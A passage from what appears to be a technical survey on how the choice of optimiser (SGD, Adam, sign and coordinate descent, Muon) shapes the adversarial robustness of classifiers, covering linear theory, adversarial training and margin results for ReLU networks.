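The adaptive methods were slightly more accurate than SGD on the original images, but SGD was more accurate on altered images in almost every test on all seven datasets. In a few of the tests with the weakest alterations, Adam or RMSProp led by little more than one percentage point at most. The SGD networks were still far from robust, since modest attacks caused errors on most CIFAR-10 images.

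Ma and colleagues checked several other explanations. SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients, was about as robust as plain SGD on most datasets they tried. The gap between SGD and the adaptive methods largely persisted with batch normalisation and also appeared in a network that classifies spoken words. A test with a vision transformer is less informative because Adam had already trained most of that network, the optimisers being compared adjusted only its final layers, and every version had an accuracy below 7% under the weakest ℓ2 attack.

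### Directions that the training data leave free

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to parts of the input that hardly matter for ordinary accuracy. They describe each image as a sum of cosine waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine checkerboard patterns. Natural images contain mostly slow waves. Networks trained on images with more than half of the waves removed, either the fastest or the weakest, stayed accurate on unmodified test images.

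A network can therefore reach a low training loss without learning how to respond to these waves. The training data barely constrain its response, so the optimiser can influence it. Similarly, in linear regression, weights orthogonal to every training input have no effect on the training error.

To test this idea, Ma and colleagues divided the waves into ten equal bands and added the same amount of random noise to one band at a time. Noise in the slowest band lowered the accuracy of all networks by a similar amount. As the bands got faster, the effect on the SGD networks soon fell to almost nothing. The Adam and RMSProp networks were more sensitive, and on CIFAR-100, noise in the middle and upper-middle bands greatly reduced their accuracy.

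Because the experiment used random noise, it shows where the networks are sensitive but not which perturbations an attacker would choose. It also doesn't explain how an adaptive method makes networks sensitive to waves that the training data barely contain. To explain this, Ma and colleagues use a linear regression model with only three inputs.

### A three-dimensional example

The three inputs can be described by three waves: a constant, a slow wave and a fast wave proportional to (1, −2, 1). In the data, the constant part has variance 0.01 and the slow part has variance 0.0025. The target gives them weights of 5 and 10, respectively. The fast part is always zero in the data, so the model can give it any weight and still predict perfectly. A non-zero weight only lengthens the weight vector, which makes the model more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks.

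Gradient descent never changes the weight on the fast part, because its updates stay in the span of the inputs. Sign gradient descent can leave this span. For example, the vector (5, 2, −1) has no fast part, since 5 − 2×2 − 1 = 0, but its signs (1, 1, −1) do, since 1 − 2 − 1 = −2. These contributions add up to a substantial weight on the fast part by the time the constant part's weight has settled near 5. The training loss doesn't depend on the fast part's weight, so reducing the loss doesn't require removing it.

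Ma and colleagues ran the methods from the same small starting weights, and all reached near-zero ordinary risk. Sign gradient descent had 1.146 times the ℓ2-adversarial risk of gradient descent, within the theoretical range of 1.04 to 1.15. Adam and RMSProp also ended with higher adversarial risk than gradient descent.

These results concern ℓ2 attacks. The following table extends the example to the other norms and adds coordinate descent. It gives the final weights on the three original inputs and the largest output change per unit of attack radius, where a smaller change means greater robustness. The values are calculated from the update rules for very small steps starting from zero.

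| Optimiser | Final weights | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (10.0, 2.9, −4.2) | 17.0 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| Sign gradient descent | (8.2, 6.4, −6.0) | 20.6 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Coordinate descent | (11.4, 0, −2.7) | 14.1 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

Each optimiser again does best against the attack matched to it in the classification theorem. Sign gradient descent puts weight on the fast wave, which makes the three weights more equal in size. This lowers the largest weight and so protects against ℓ1 attacks. But the theorem gives no guarantee for regression problems like this one, and sign gradient descent does not reach 7.6, the lowest possible value for ℓ1 attacks.

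An earlier paper, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), analyses a learning problem that Wilson and colleagues constructed to show that adaptive methods can generalise poorly. On this problem, SGD again finds a more robust solution than the adaptive method under the more common attack norms, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

### Does the match survive in deep networks?

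The results for image classifiers agree with the linear theory on ℓ2 attacks, where SGD should do best. On ℓ∞ attacks, coordinate descent should do best according to the theory, which does not rank SGD against Adam in general, although gradient descent beats sign gradient descent in both examples above. An ℓ1 attack would be the most informative test, because the linear theory predicts that Adam should beat SGD there. Ma and colleagues tested only noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks, so their results cannot show whether SGD did better because it suits the attacks tested or because it is more robust in general.

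One link between a deep network's weights and its robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, but multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound. This bound was lower for networks trained with SGD than for those trained with Adam or RMSProp on all seven datasets.

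However, differences in the bound are a poor guide to differences in robustness. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 for Adam, a difference of less than 4%, yet average accuracy on altered images was 55.7% for SGD and 45.3% for Adam. On Caltech101, a dataset of objects in about 100 categories, the bound for RMSProp was 75% higher than for Adam, but their average accuracies differed by only two percentage points. The bound can be far above the true constant, and it doesn't account for how much the network's outputs must change before the predicted class does.

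An optimiser acts on a network's parameters, while an attacker acts on its input. In a one-layer linear model, each weight belongs to one input feature, so small weights in a given norm directly limit a particular attack. The relevant attack changes with as few as two convolutional layers. In ReLU networks, a large margin relative to the size of the parameters does not guarantee a large distance to the decision boundary in input space.

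Mirror descent applies the gradient to a transformed version of the weights and then converts the result back. Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the limit of infinitely small steps. For one transformation, called hyperbolic entropy, each weight w changes at a rate proportional to √(w² + λ) times its gradient, so larger weights change faster for the same gradient. They prove that, with the exponential loss, training converges in direction to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the parameters' ℓ1 norm. In a one-layer linear classifier, this point is the true minimum, so by the dual-norm result the classifier is maximally robust to ℓ∞ attacks. In a deep network, the theorem concerns the ℓ1 norm of all the parameters together, which has no such direct connection to an attack.

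They also show that training may end long before the preference takes effect. For a one-layer model with n weights, they estimate that the time needed to approach the ℓ1 solution grows as e^(n√λ). With 1,000 weights and λ = 0.01 this is e^100, but setting λ to 1/n² removes the exponential growth. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a related transformation, a large λ left the distribution of weights close to that of ordinary gradient descent. Their experiments measure accuracy and how many weights can be removed, but not resistance to attacks.

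In a nonlinear network, the match can even reverse. Vasudeva and colleagues study two-layer ReLU networks on data with two informative features. One class forms two clusters, centred in one of their examples at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and the other forms a single cluster around (−0.375, 0). They prove that gradient flow aligns every neuron with the first feature, so the boundary between the classes is the line x₁ = 0. Under sign gradient descent, some neurons also learn the second feature, and in a wide network the boundary bends around the single cluster, along 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. The proofs assume unlimited data and a simplified loss, but Adam and gradient descent differed in the same way in experiments with 5,000 examples and the logistic loss.

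These boundaries imply that the smallest ℓ2 change that moves any cluster centre across is 0.225 for gradient flow and 0.31 for sign gradient descent. Gradient flow is therefore less robust here to ℓ2 attacks, the attacks it resists best in linear models. A ReLU network can represent the bent boundary, but gradient flow learns a straight one.

Vasudeva and colleagues found related advantages for Adam on real images. They trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a small coloured patch that also revealed the class. When they swapped the patch colours at test time, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. The Adam network's margins on the training examples were also generally larger. These tests show that the Adam network relied less on a misleading feature, but they include no adversarial attacks, and a network that doesn't rely on the patch can still be easy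 to fool with small changes to the digits.

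## Implicit regularisation during adversarial training

In linear regression, the result of adversarial training often does not depend on the optimiser, because at small radii the exact fit with the smallest dual norm minimises the loss. In classification with the exponential or logistic loss, many classifiers can fit the perturbed training set, and the optimiser still determines which one training reaches.

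### Why the loss leaves a choice

The worst-case output of a linear classifier on example i is y_i(w·x_i) − r‖w‖∗. If this is positive on every training example, scaling up the weights without bound drives the adversarial training loss to zero. Let r* be the largest input-space margin that any linear classifier achieves on the training set. When r is below r*, a range of weight directions usually gives positive worst-case outputs on every training example, and the loss approaches zero along all of them.

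In the previous section's two-point example, the inputs are x and −x, and the first feature of x is 10 while the other 100 are each 1. For ℓ∞ attacks, r* is 10. Adversarial training at radius 0.5 can drive the loss to zero with equal weights, which are robust only up to radius 1.1, or with a classifier that uses only the first feature, which is robust up to radius 10.

### Gradient descent on worst-case inputs

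In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show that, with the exponential loss and ℓ2 attacks of radius r below r*, gradient descent reaches the same classifier in adversarial training as in ordinary training. The worst-case output divided by ‖w‖₂ equals the ordinary output divided by ‖w‖₂, minus r, so the same classifier maximises both.

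Adversarial training can converge to its final direction much faster than ordinary training, in which the length of the weights grows only as log t. Li and colleagues set r just below r*, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√T for a run of T steps. The worst-case outputs then stay small even when the weights are long, so training keeps lengthening the weights until their length is roughly of order √T. The part of the weights perpendicular to the final direction stays bounded, so the distance from that direction falls roughly as 1/√T instead of 1/log T. The speed-up requires knowing r* in advance, and the proof assumes that the training points nearest the boundary span the whole input space.

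For ℓ∞ attacks, the final classifier does change. Gradient descent converges to the classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those whose worst-case output is at least 1 on every training example. In the example, this makes each weight proportional to its feature's value minus r, or zero if r exceeds that value.

The proof by Li and colleagues needs step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove convergence to the same direction for ℓ∞ attacks and the logistic loss with any constant step size. The distance from that direction falls as log log t / log t, and they give a two-point dataset on which it falls no faster.

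They also show that the adversarial training loss can stay high for a long time. For any number of steps T above a threshold, they construct a single training example on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. The example has one large feature and a huge number of features smaller than the attack radius. The robust solution gives these small features zero weight, but gradient descent makes their weights jump back and forth across zero, and together they cancel the progress on the large feature. The construction is extreme, using 1.6 billion small features for T = 100.

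### The theorem for other optimisers

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extend the result to steepest descent in any ℓp norm, in the limit of infinitely small steps. Write ‖w‖_opt for the norm that defines the optimiser. For any starting point, and any dataset that some linear classifier separates at the attack radius, training with the exponential loss converges to the largest possible value of

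(smallest worst-case output) / ‖w‖_opt.

Equivalently, the weights approach the direction of the classifier with the smallest ‖w‖_opt among those whose worst-case output is at least 1 on every training example.

The argument for ordinary training also applies to adversarial training, with one extra step. Let γ be the largest value of the ratio and u a weight vector of norm 1 that achieves it. Moving the weights a distance s along u raises each y_i(w·x_i) by s·y_i(u·x_i) and, by the triangle inequality, raises ‖w‖∗ by at most s‖u‖∗. Every worst-case output therefore rises by at least γs, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

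The table applies the theorem to the example. It gives the smallest ℓ∞ attack that changes the prediction at either training point after ℓ∞-adversarial training.

| Training radius | Gradient descent | Sign gradient descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Coordinate descent finds the most robust classifier even without adversarial training. With adversarial training, gradient descent finds gradually more robust classifiers as the perturbation radius grows, while sign gradient descent does not improve until the radius exceeds the size of the small features.

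### Why the optimiser stops mattering at the largest radius

The same classifier also solves a problem in which the attack appears only as a penalty:

minimise ‖w‖_opt + λ‖w‖∗, subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

Li and colleagues showed this for gradient descent, and Tsilivis and colleagues state it for the whole family. To find λ, scale each classifier so that its smallest ordinary output is 1. Its smallest worst-case output is then 1 − r‖w‖∗, which is at most γ‖w‖_opt by the definition of γ. Rearranging gives

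‖w‖_opt + (r/γ)‖w‖∗ ≥ 1/γ,

with equality only for classifiers that reach the largest ratio. So λ = r/γ.

As r approaches r*, the worst-case outputs shrink towards zero, so γ does too and λ goes to infinity. For gradient descent in the example, λ is 0.05 at radius 0.5, 1 at radius 5 and 99 at radius 9.9. The dual norm then dominates the sum, and every optimiser approaches the classifier with the largest margin against the attack. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that at r* itself, any classifier that separates the perturbed training set is optimal for every choice of ‖w‖_opt. This fits the experiments by Faghri and colleagues, in which adversarial training needed a radius of exactly r*.

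Beyond r*, no linear classifier fits the whole perturbed training set. Li and colleagues prove that the adversarial training loss then has a single finite minimum, which is also the minimum of the ordinary loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖∗. The optimiser can affect how quickly training reaches this minimum but not which solution it finds.

### When ℓ2 regularisation is better against ℓ∞ attacks

The dual norm gives the best protection at the training points, but not necessarily on new inputs. Yin and others (2019) and Awasthi and others (2020) recommended penalising the ℓ1 norm to defend against ℓ∞ attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the better choice of norm also depends on how many features matter and how many are active in each input.

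They assume that a vector of true weights θ classifies every input correctly, even after an attack of radius r. For classifiers that maximise the worst-case ratio on n training examples, they bound the error on new inputs under attack. Apart from constants and a term common to both, the bounds are 1/√n times

- ‖θ‖₁ × (largest ‖x‖∞ × √(log d) + r) for the ℓ1 norm
- ‖θ‖₂ × (largest ‖x‖₂ + r√d) for the ℓ2 norm.

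The table gives the values of these expressions for 512 features. A dense vector has 512 entries of size about 1, and a sparse one has four.

| True weights | Inputs | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 1,279 + 512r | 512 + 512r |
| Sparse | Dense | 10 + 4r | 45 + 45r |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,279 + 512r | 45 + 512r |
| Sparse | Sparse | 10 + 4r | 4 + 45r |

If the true weights and inputs are both dense, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor, which matters less as the attack radius grows. If the true weights are sparse and the inputs are dense, the ℓ1 norm is better with or without an attack. If both are sparse, the bounds are similar without an attack, but the ℓ2 bound grows much faster with the radius.

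When the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, a small ℓ2 norm is better than a small ℓ1 norm, even under ℓ∞ attacks. A classifier with a small ℓ1 norm tends to use few features, and a new input with only four active features may contain none of them. The attack term cannot reverse this order because r must be small. The true weights can withstand an attack only if r‖θ‖₁ = 512r is no larger than their output, which is at most about 4 for such inputs.

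### Squaring the parameters

The architecture can change the preference even when the model remains linear in its input. A diagonal linear network has two parameters, u_j and v_j, for each feature and computes w·x with

w_j = u_j² − v_j².

Any real number is a difference of two squares, so the network can represent exactly the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model.

Gradient descent now favours a small squared length of the parameters u and v, rather than of w. To produce a weight w_j = 9, the network can use u_j = 3 and v_j = 0, which contributes 9 to the squared length. Using u_j = 5 and v_j = 4 gives the same weight but contributes 41. For any weight, the contribution is smallest when one of the two parameters is zero, and it then equals |w_j|. The smallest squared length for a given w is therefore its ℓ1 norm, so gradient descent on this network favours a small ℓ1 norm, as coordinate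 descent does in an ordinary linear model.

The training dynamics support the same conclusion. Under gradient flow, w_j changes at a rate proportional to (u_j² + v_j²) times its gradient. If all parameters start small, weights that grow early then grow faster, while the others barely move. Jacobs and Montúfar's hyperbolic entropy transformation, described in the previous section, has the same effect.

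Tsilivis and colleagues base their result for adversarial training on a 2022 theorem by Lyu and Zhu. The theorem guarantees only that, if the loss goes to zero, the parameters converge in direction to a KKT point, which can be far from optimal here. In the example, a network that gives the strong feature no weight and relies on the 100 weak ones is also a KKT point, because the gradient of a squared parameter is zero at zero. Tsilivis and colleagues expect that convergence to the true minimum can be proved.

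### Experiments with linear models

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data with 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. They estimated r* for each dataset, then ran ℓ∞-adversarial training at smaller radii, using gradient descent, coordinate descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal network. For each method, they measured the robust generalisation gap, which is the accuracy under attack on the training set minus that on new data.

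With dense weights and inputs, the three methods had similar gaps in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the gap for gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger than for the other two. The bounds implied nearly equal performance at larger radii, so they understate how much the ℓ1 preference can help.

With sparse true weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already outperformed gradient descent in ordinary training, and the gap widened in adversarial training at a quarter of r*. Gradient descent still did better in some cases with dense true weights and sparse inputs. Close to r*, the methods performed similarly.

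The more robust method was not always more accurate on unchanged inputs. When the weights and inputs were dense and the training radius was half r*, coordinate descent generalised better under attack, but gradient descent generalised better on unchanged inputs.

### Neural networks

No comparable theorem shows which optimiser suits a given attack in a nonlinear network. For ordinary training of homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without biases, *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proves that any limit of steepest descent with infinitely small steps is a KKT point of a margin problem in the optimiser's norm. But this margin is measured in parameter space, not in the input space that attacks perturb.

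In *The Price of Implicit Bias*, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign gradient descent on two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms. They trained the networks to tell handwritten 2s from 7s on small random subsets of the MNIST digit dataset. The choice of optimiser hardly affected test accuracy in ordinary training. In ℓ∞-adversarial training at radius 0.2, networks trained with either method classified every attacked training image correctly, but those trained with sign gradient descent were 4.11 percentage points more accurate on attacked test images, averaged over three runs.

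This result differs from the linear case, where sign gradient descent is poorly matched to ℓ∞ attacks. The order reversed again in convolutional networks with biases, trained on all ten digits, where gradient descent was more robust and its lead grew with larger radii and fewer training examples. In the hardest settings, the researchers stopped training at a higher loss because the networks were difficult to fit, so those comparisons may not reflect the solutions each optimiser would eventually reach.

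### Robust overfitting

In the MNIST experiment, accuracy on attacked test images rose and then fell with gradient descent, even as the fit to the attacked training images kept improving. It did not fall with sign gradient descent. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this decline robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tested. The table gives the percentage of test images that their networks misclassified under ℓ∞ attacks.

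| Dataset | Attack radius | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest error came shortly after the learning rate was first cut. Stopping there made standard adversarial training about as robust as TRADES, a later method that had seemed clearly better. Neither weight penalties nor data augmentation did better than early stopping, except at some checkpoints of networks trained with additional unlabelled images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at larger attack radii.

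Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting may come from the optimiser's implicit bias taking effect late in training, and that a better-suited bias could weaken it. This is compatible with *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024), which proves that, under conditions on the data and the attack, infinitely many large networks have almost no adversarial training error and still classify new inputs robustly. A near-perfect fit to attacked data is therefore not harmful in itself, though the proof constructs these networks and does not show that training finds them.

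*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective instead. In standard adversarial training, the attacks maximise the same loss that the network minimises. When the attacks targeted the classification margin directly, robust overfitting disappeared in the tests. Both explanations could be partly right, since changing the objective also changes which networks fit the data.

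Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that the optimiser matters. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Muon, which replaces each layer's update with a nearby matrix whose singular values are all about 1. According to *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026), this corresponds to steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The next table gives the accuracy in per cent of an 18-layer network under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

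| Optimiser | ℓ∞ training, best | ℓ∞ training, end | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training, best | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 45.8 | 41.7 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| AdamW | 39.6 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 32.8 |
| Muon | 43.9 | 43.7 | 39.7 | 38.6 |

SGD had the best checkpoint in both settings but lost four to five points by the end, while Muon lost about one point or less and finished ahead. The comparison does not isolate implicit regularisation, because all the networks also trained with weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights. Yan and colleagues prove that Muon with weight decay bounds each layer's spectral norm, but at the weight decay they used, the bound is about 2,000, far too high to explain the robustness they measured. SGD remained ahead of Muon on vision transformers and on ImageNet.

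## ReLU networks: why maximising the margin in weight space can reduce robustness

In a linear classifier, gradient descent's bias towards small weights also favours a large distance between the training points and the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, keeping the weights small can reduce that distance. Gradient flow is still biased towards parameters that are small relative to the outputs, but Vardi and colleagues prove that on some datasets every network it can converge to is vulnerable to small ℓ2 attacks, even though a much more robust two-layer network fits the same data.

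### What gradient flow converges to

Their proof builds on a theorem about the end of training. Lyu and Li (2019) proved most of it in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved the rest in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*.

The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. For a two-layer ReLU network with biases only in the first layer, the power is 2, because each neuron's value and its outgoing weight are both multiplied by α. Deeper ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no skip connections (links that bypass a layer) and no biases after the first layer.

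Let θ be the vector of all the parameters and f(x; θ) the output on input x. With the exponential loss, the theorem requires the total loss to fall below 1 at some point during training. Each example's loss is then below 1, so the network classifies every example correctly. For the logistic loss the threshold is log 2. From then on, the loss goes to zero, the length of θ goes to infinity, and the direction θ/‖θ‖₂ converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

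minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to y_i f(x_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

For a two-layer network, this problem is equivalent to maximising the parameter-space margin, the smallest y_i f(x_i; θ) divided by ‖θ‖₂², because if we scale each correct network so that its smallest y_i f(x_i; θ) is 1, the network with the largest margin has the shortest parameter vector.

A KKT point meets three conditions:

- every y_i f(x_i; θ) is at least 1
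- θ is a weighted sum of the gradients of y_i f(x_i; θ) with respect to the parameters, with weights λ_i ≥ 0
- λ_i is zero for every example on which y_i f(x_i; θ) is greater than 1.

The last two conditions reflect how gradient flow behaves late in training. With the exponential loss, it moves θ along a sum of these gradients, weighting example i by e^(−y_i f(x_i; θ)). Once the direction of θ has settled, θ must be parallel to that sum. As the outputs grow, the sum comes to depend almost entirely on the examples with the smallest outputs, because the other weights become negligible in comparison.

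Lyu and Li's proof rests on a quantity that never decreases once the network classifies every example correctly. Let L be the total exponential loss of a two-layer network, ρ the length of θ and q_i = y_i f(x_i; θ). Homogeneity implies that ρ grows at a rate of

(2/ρ) × (q₁e^(−q₁) + … + q_n e^(−q_n)) ≥ (2/ρ) × L log(1/L).

The inequality holds because every q_i is at least log(1/L). Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of θ, which is at least the squared growth rate of ρ. Together, these facts imply that the relative growth rate of log(1/L) is at least twice that of ρ, so log(1/L)/ρ² never decreases. This ratio differs from the parameter-space margin by at most (log n)/ρ², which goes to zero.

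Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of θ converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge for a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks, by showing that the path traced by θ/‖θ‖₂ has finite length.

Convergence to a KKT point does not guarantee the largest possible margin. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, prove that gradient flow reaches the global optimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth. But for two-layer ReLU networks, they construct a dataset on which training from a random start has a positive probability of converging to a point that is not even a local optimum.

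The original theorem describes training ReLU networks with infinitely small steps. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, extend it to SGD with a constant step size, assuming that the parameter-space margin stays above some positive value late in training. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same margin problem for Adam and Muon, but on smooth networks, which excludes ReLU.

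### Why this margin is not a distance

In a linear model, the weights are also the slope of the output, so dividing the output by their length gives the distance to the decision boundary.

In a two-layer ReLU network, the slope at an input is the sum of v_j w_j over the active neurons, where w_j is neuron j's incoming weight vector and v_j its outgoing weight. The length of this sum is at most the sum of |v_j|‖w_j‖₂ over all neurons, which in turn is at most ½‖θ‖₂². The distance from a correctly classified input to the decision boundary is therefore at least

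2 y f(x; θ) / ‖θ‖₂².

Lyu and Li use a bound of this kind to suggest that longer training may make a network more robust. In their experiments with convolutional networks, the parameter-space margin kept growing after the networks fitted the training data, and robustness to ℓ2 attacks improved noticeably on both training and test images.

But the bound is only a lower limit. It adds up the slopes of all the neurons, including those that are inactive near the input and those that cancel each other, and it also includes the biases. A network with a small parameter-space margin can therefore be far more robust than the bound implies. If two networks fit the same data, the one with the larger parameter-space margin can have the smaller distance to the boundary.

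### An example with orthogonal inputs

Vardi and colleagues show this with a dataset of d examples in d dimensions, where d is even. Input x_i is √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first half of the examples have label +1 and the second half −1. Any two inputs are √(2d) apart, so no classifier can be robust at every training point to changes larger than half that distance, about 0.71√d.

Their first network has one neuron per input, with weights w_j = 2x_j/d, bias −1 and outgoing weight y_j. Before the ReLU, neuron j has the value 2 − 1 = 1 at its own input and −1 at every other input, so it is active only at its own. The weight vector has length 2/√d, so an attack of length r shifts the value before the ReLU by at most 2r/√d, which is less than 1 when r < √d/2. The input's own neuron then stays active, all the others stay inactive, and the prediction does not change.

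The second network halves the weights to x_j/d and sets the biases to zero. It gives the same outputs, +1 and −1, on the training inputs. But now every neuron is exactly at its threshold on all the inputs other than its own, so an attacker can activate many neurons at once. Take an input from the positive class and add 4/√d to each of the d/2 coordinates that belong to the negative class. Each of the corresponding neurons rises from 0 to 4/d. Together they lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. The length of the change is

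(4/√d) × √(d/2) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83,

regardless of the number of dimensions.

For comparison, the boundary of the largest-margin linear classifier is at distance 1 from every training input. For y_i(w·x_i) to be at least 1 on every example, the weight on coordinate i must have the sign of y_i and an absolute value of at least 1/√d. The shortest such w has d entries of exactly this size, so its length is √(d × 1/d) = 1 and the distance is 1/‖w‖ = 1. Adding a constant term to the classifier does not increase this distance.

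The second network illustrates the pull towards small parameters, but Vardi and colleagues do not prove that training converges to it. With trainable biases, it is not even a KKT point. For a two-layer ReLU network, the KKT conditions require each neuron to satisfy

w_j = c₁x₁ + … + c_n x_n and b_j = c₁ + … + c_n, with c_i = λ_i y_i v_j s_ij.

Here s_ij is the slope of neuron j's ReLU on example i. It is 1 if the neuron is active, 0 if it is inactive, and any value from 0 to 1 if the neuron is exactly at its threshold. A neuron with weights x_j/d would need a bias of 1/d, not zero.

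These conditions make it possible to find a KKT point for this dataset by hand. One such network has just two neurons:

f(x) = max(0, u·x + 1/4) − max(0, u′·x + 1/4).

The vector u has entries 3/(4√d) on the positive-class coordinates and −1/(4√d) on the negative-class ones, and u′ has these the other way round. On a positive input, the first neuron has the value 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 and the second is at its threshold, −1/4 + 1/4 = 0. (In the KKT conditions, s_ij is 1/3 for each neuron on the inputs of the opposite class, and each neuron's outgoing weight has the same length as its incoming weights and bias together.)

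When both neurons are active, the biases cancel and the output is (u − u′)·x, which is the largest-margin linear classifier. An attack that moves a positive input against this classifier's weights activates the second neuron immediately, so the network's prediction flips at the same distance, 1.

The table compares these classifiers, with the linear one written as a pair of ReLU neurons, max(0, w·x) − max(0, −w·x). Each parameter length is the smallest that can represent the function with the given neurons, after rescaling their incoming and outgoing parameters. Each distance is the size of the smallest input change that brings the output to zero. For the second network, this is about half the change worked out above.

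| Classifier | Squared parameter length, d = 100 | Squared parameter length, d = 10,000 | Distance, d = 100 | Distance, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input, bias −1 | 204 | 20,004 | 5 | 50 |
| One neuron per input, no bias | 20 | 200 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Largest-margin linear classifier | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-neuron KKT point | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |

All four networks output +1 and −1 on the training data, so a shorter parameter vector means a larger parameter-space margin. The most robust network has by far the smallest margin. Its negative biases keep each neuron inactive on other inputs and account for most of the length of its parameter vector.

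The inputs have length 10 when d = 100 and length 100 when d = 10,000. Relative to input length, the first network is equally robust in both cases, while the other three are about ten times as fragile when d = 10,000.

### The general theorem

The theorem by Vardi and colleagues extends this contrast to inputs that are only nearly orthogonal. They first prove that a robust network exists when the m training inputs have length √d and the dot product of any two is at most a·d in absolute value, for some a below 1. A two-layer network with at least m neurons can classify all the inputs correctly and withstand any perturbation of length up to (1 − a)√d/4. The construction again gives each input its own neuron with a negative bias. Inputs drawn at random from the sphere meet the condition with high probability for a = 1/2, even when their number grows as a fixed power of d.

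The result about training needs a stronger condition. Let p be the largest absolute dot product between two different inputs, and let c be the share of examples in the smaller class. The theorem assumes that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

For every network that is a KKT point of the margin problem, there is then a single vector

z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m), with η > 0,

whose length is at most of order √(d/(c²m)). Subtracting z from any positive example brings the output to −1 or below, and adding z to any negative example brings it to +1 or above.

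If the dot products stay bounded and m grows in proportion to d, an attack of constant length is enough, while the robust network tolerates attacks of order √d. For random inputs, p is of order √d log d, so m can be at most of order √d/log d. The attack then has length of order d^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, which is still a vanishing fraction of √d as d grows.

The bound shrinks as m grows because the attack combines small contributions from many training inputs. In the two-neuron construction above, m orthogonal inputs split into two classes of equal size give a distance of exactly √(d/m), which is the same order as the bound.

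For orthogonal inputs, p is zero, so the theorem covers at most (d + 1)/3 examples. The worked example has d examples, so the theorem does not apply to it. The two-neuron network shows that the worked example still has at least one fragile KKT point, but not that all its KKT points are fragile or that training reaches this one.

The constant in the bound is also large. The proof gives a length of at most (18√2/c)√(d/m). With classes of equal size, this is about 51√(d/m), which is below √d only if there are more than 2,592 examples. The condition on m then requires nearly 8,000 dimensions for orthogonal inputs and more than a billion for random ones. The theorem therefore shows how vulnerability scales with dimension, but the evidence for datasets of ordinary size comes from experiments.

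### One perturbation for every example and every network

The vector z depends only on the training data. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every example, which matches the universal adversarial perturbations that researchers have observed in trained networks. It is also the same for every KKT point, whatever the network's width or starting parameters. The theorem therefore gives one explanation for transferability, meaning that attacks designed for one trained network often work on others. An attacker who knows the training data can compute z without access to the network.

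Retraining from a different random start or with more neurons does not remove the vulnerability, because the theorem only requires that training reach a low enough loss and continue to its limit.

### The proof in three steps

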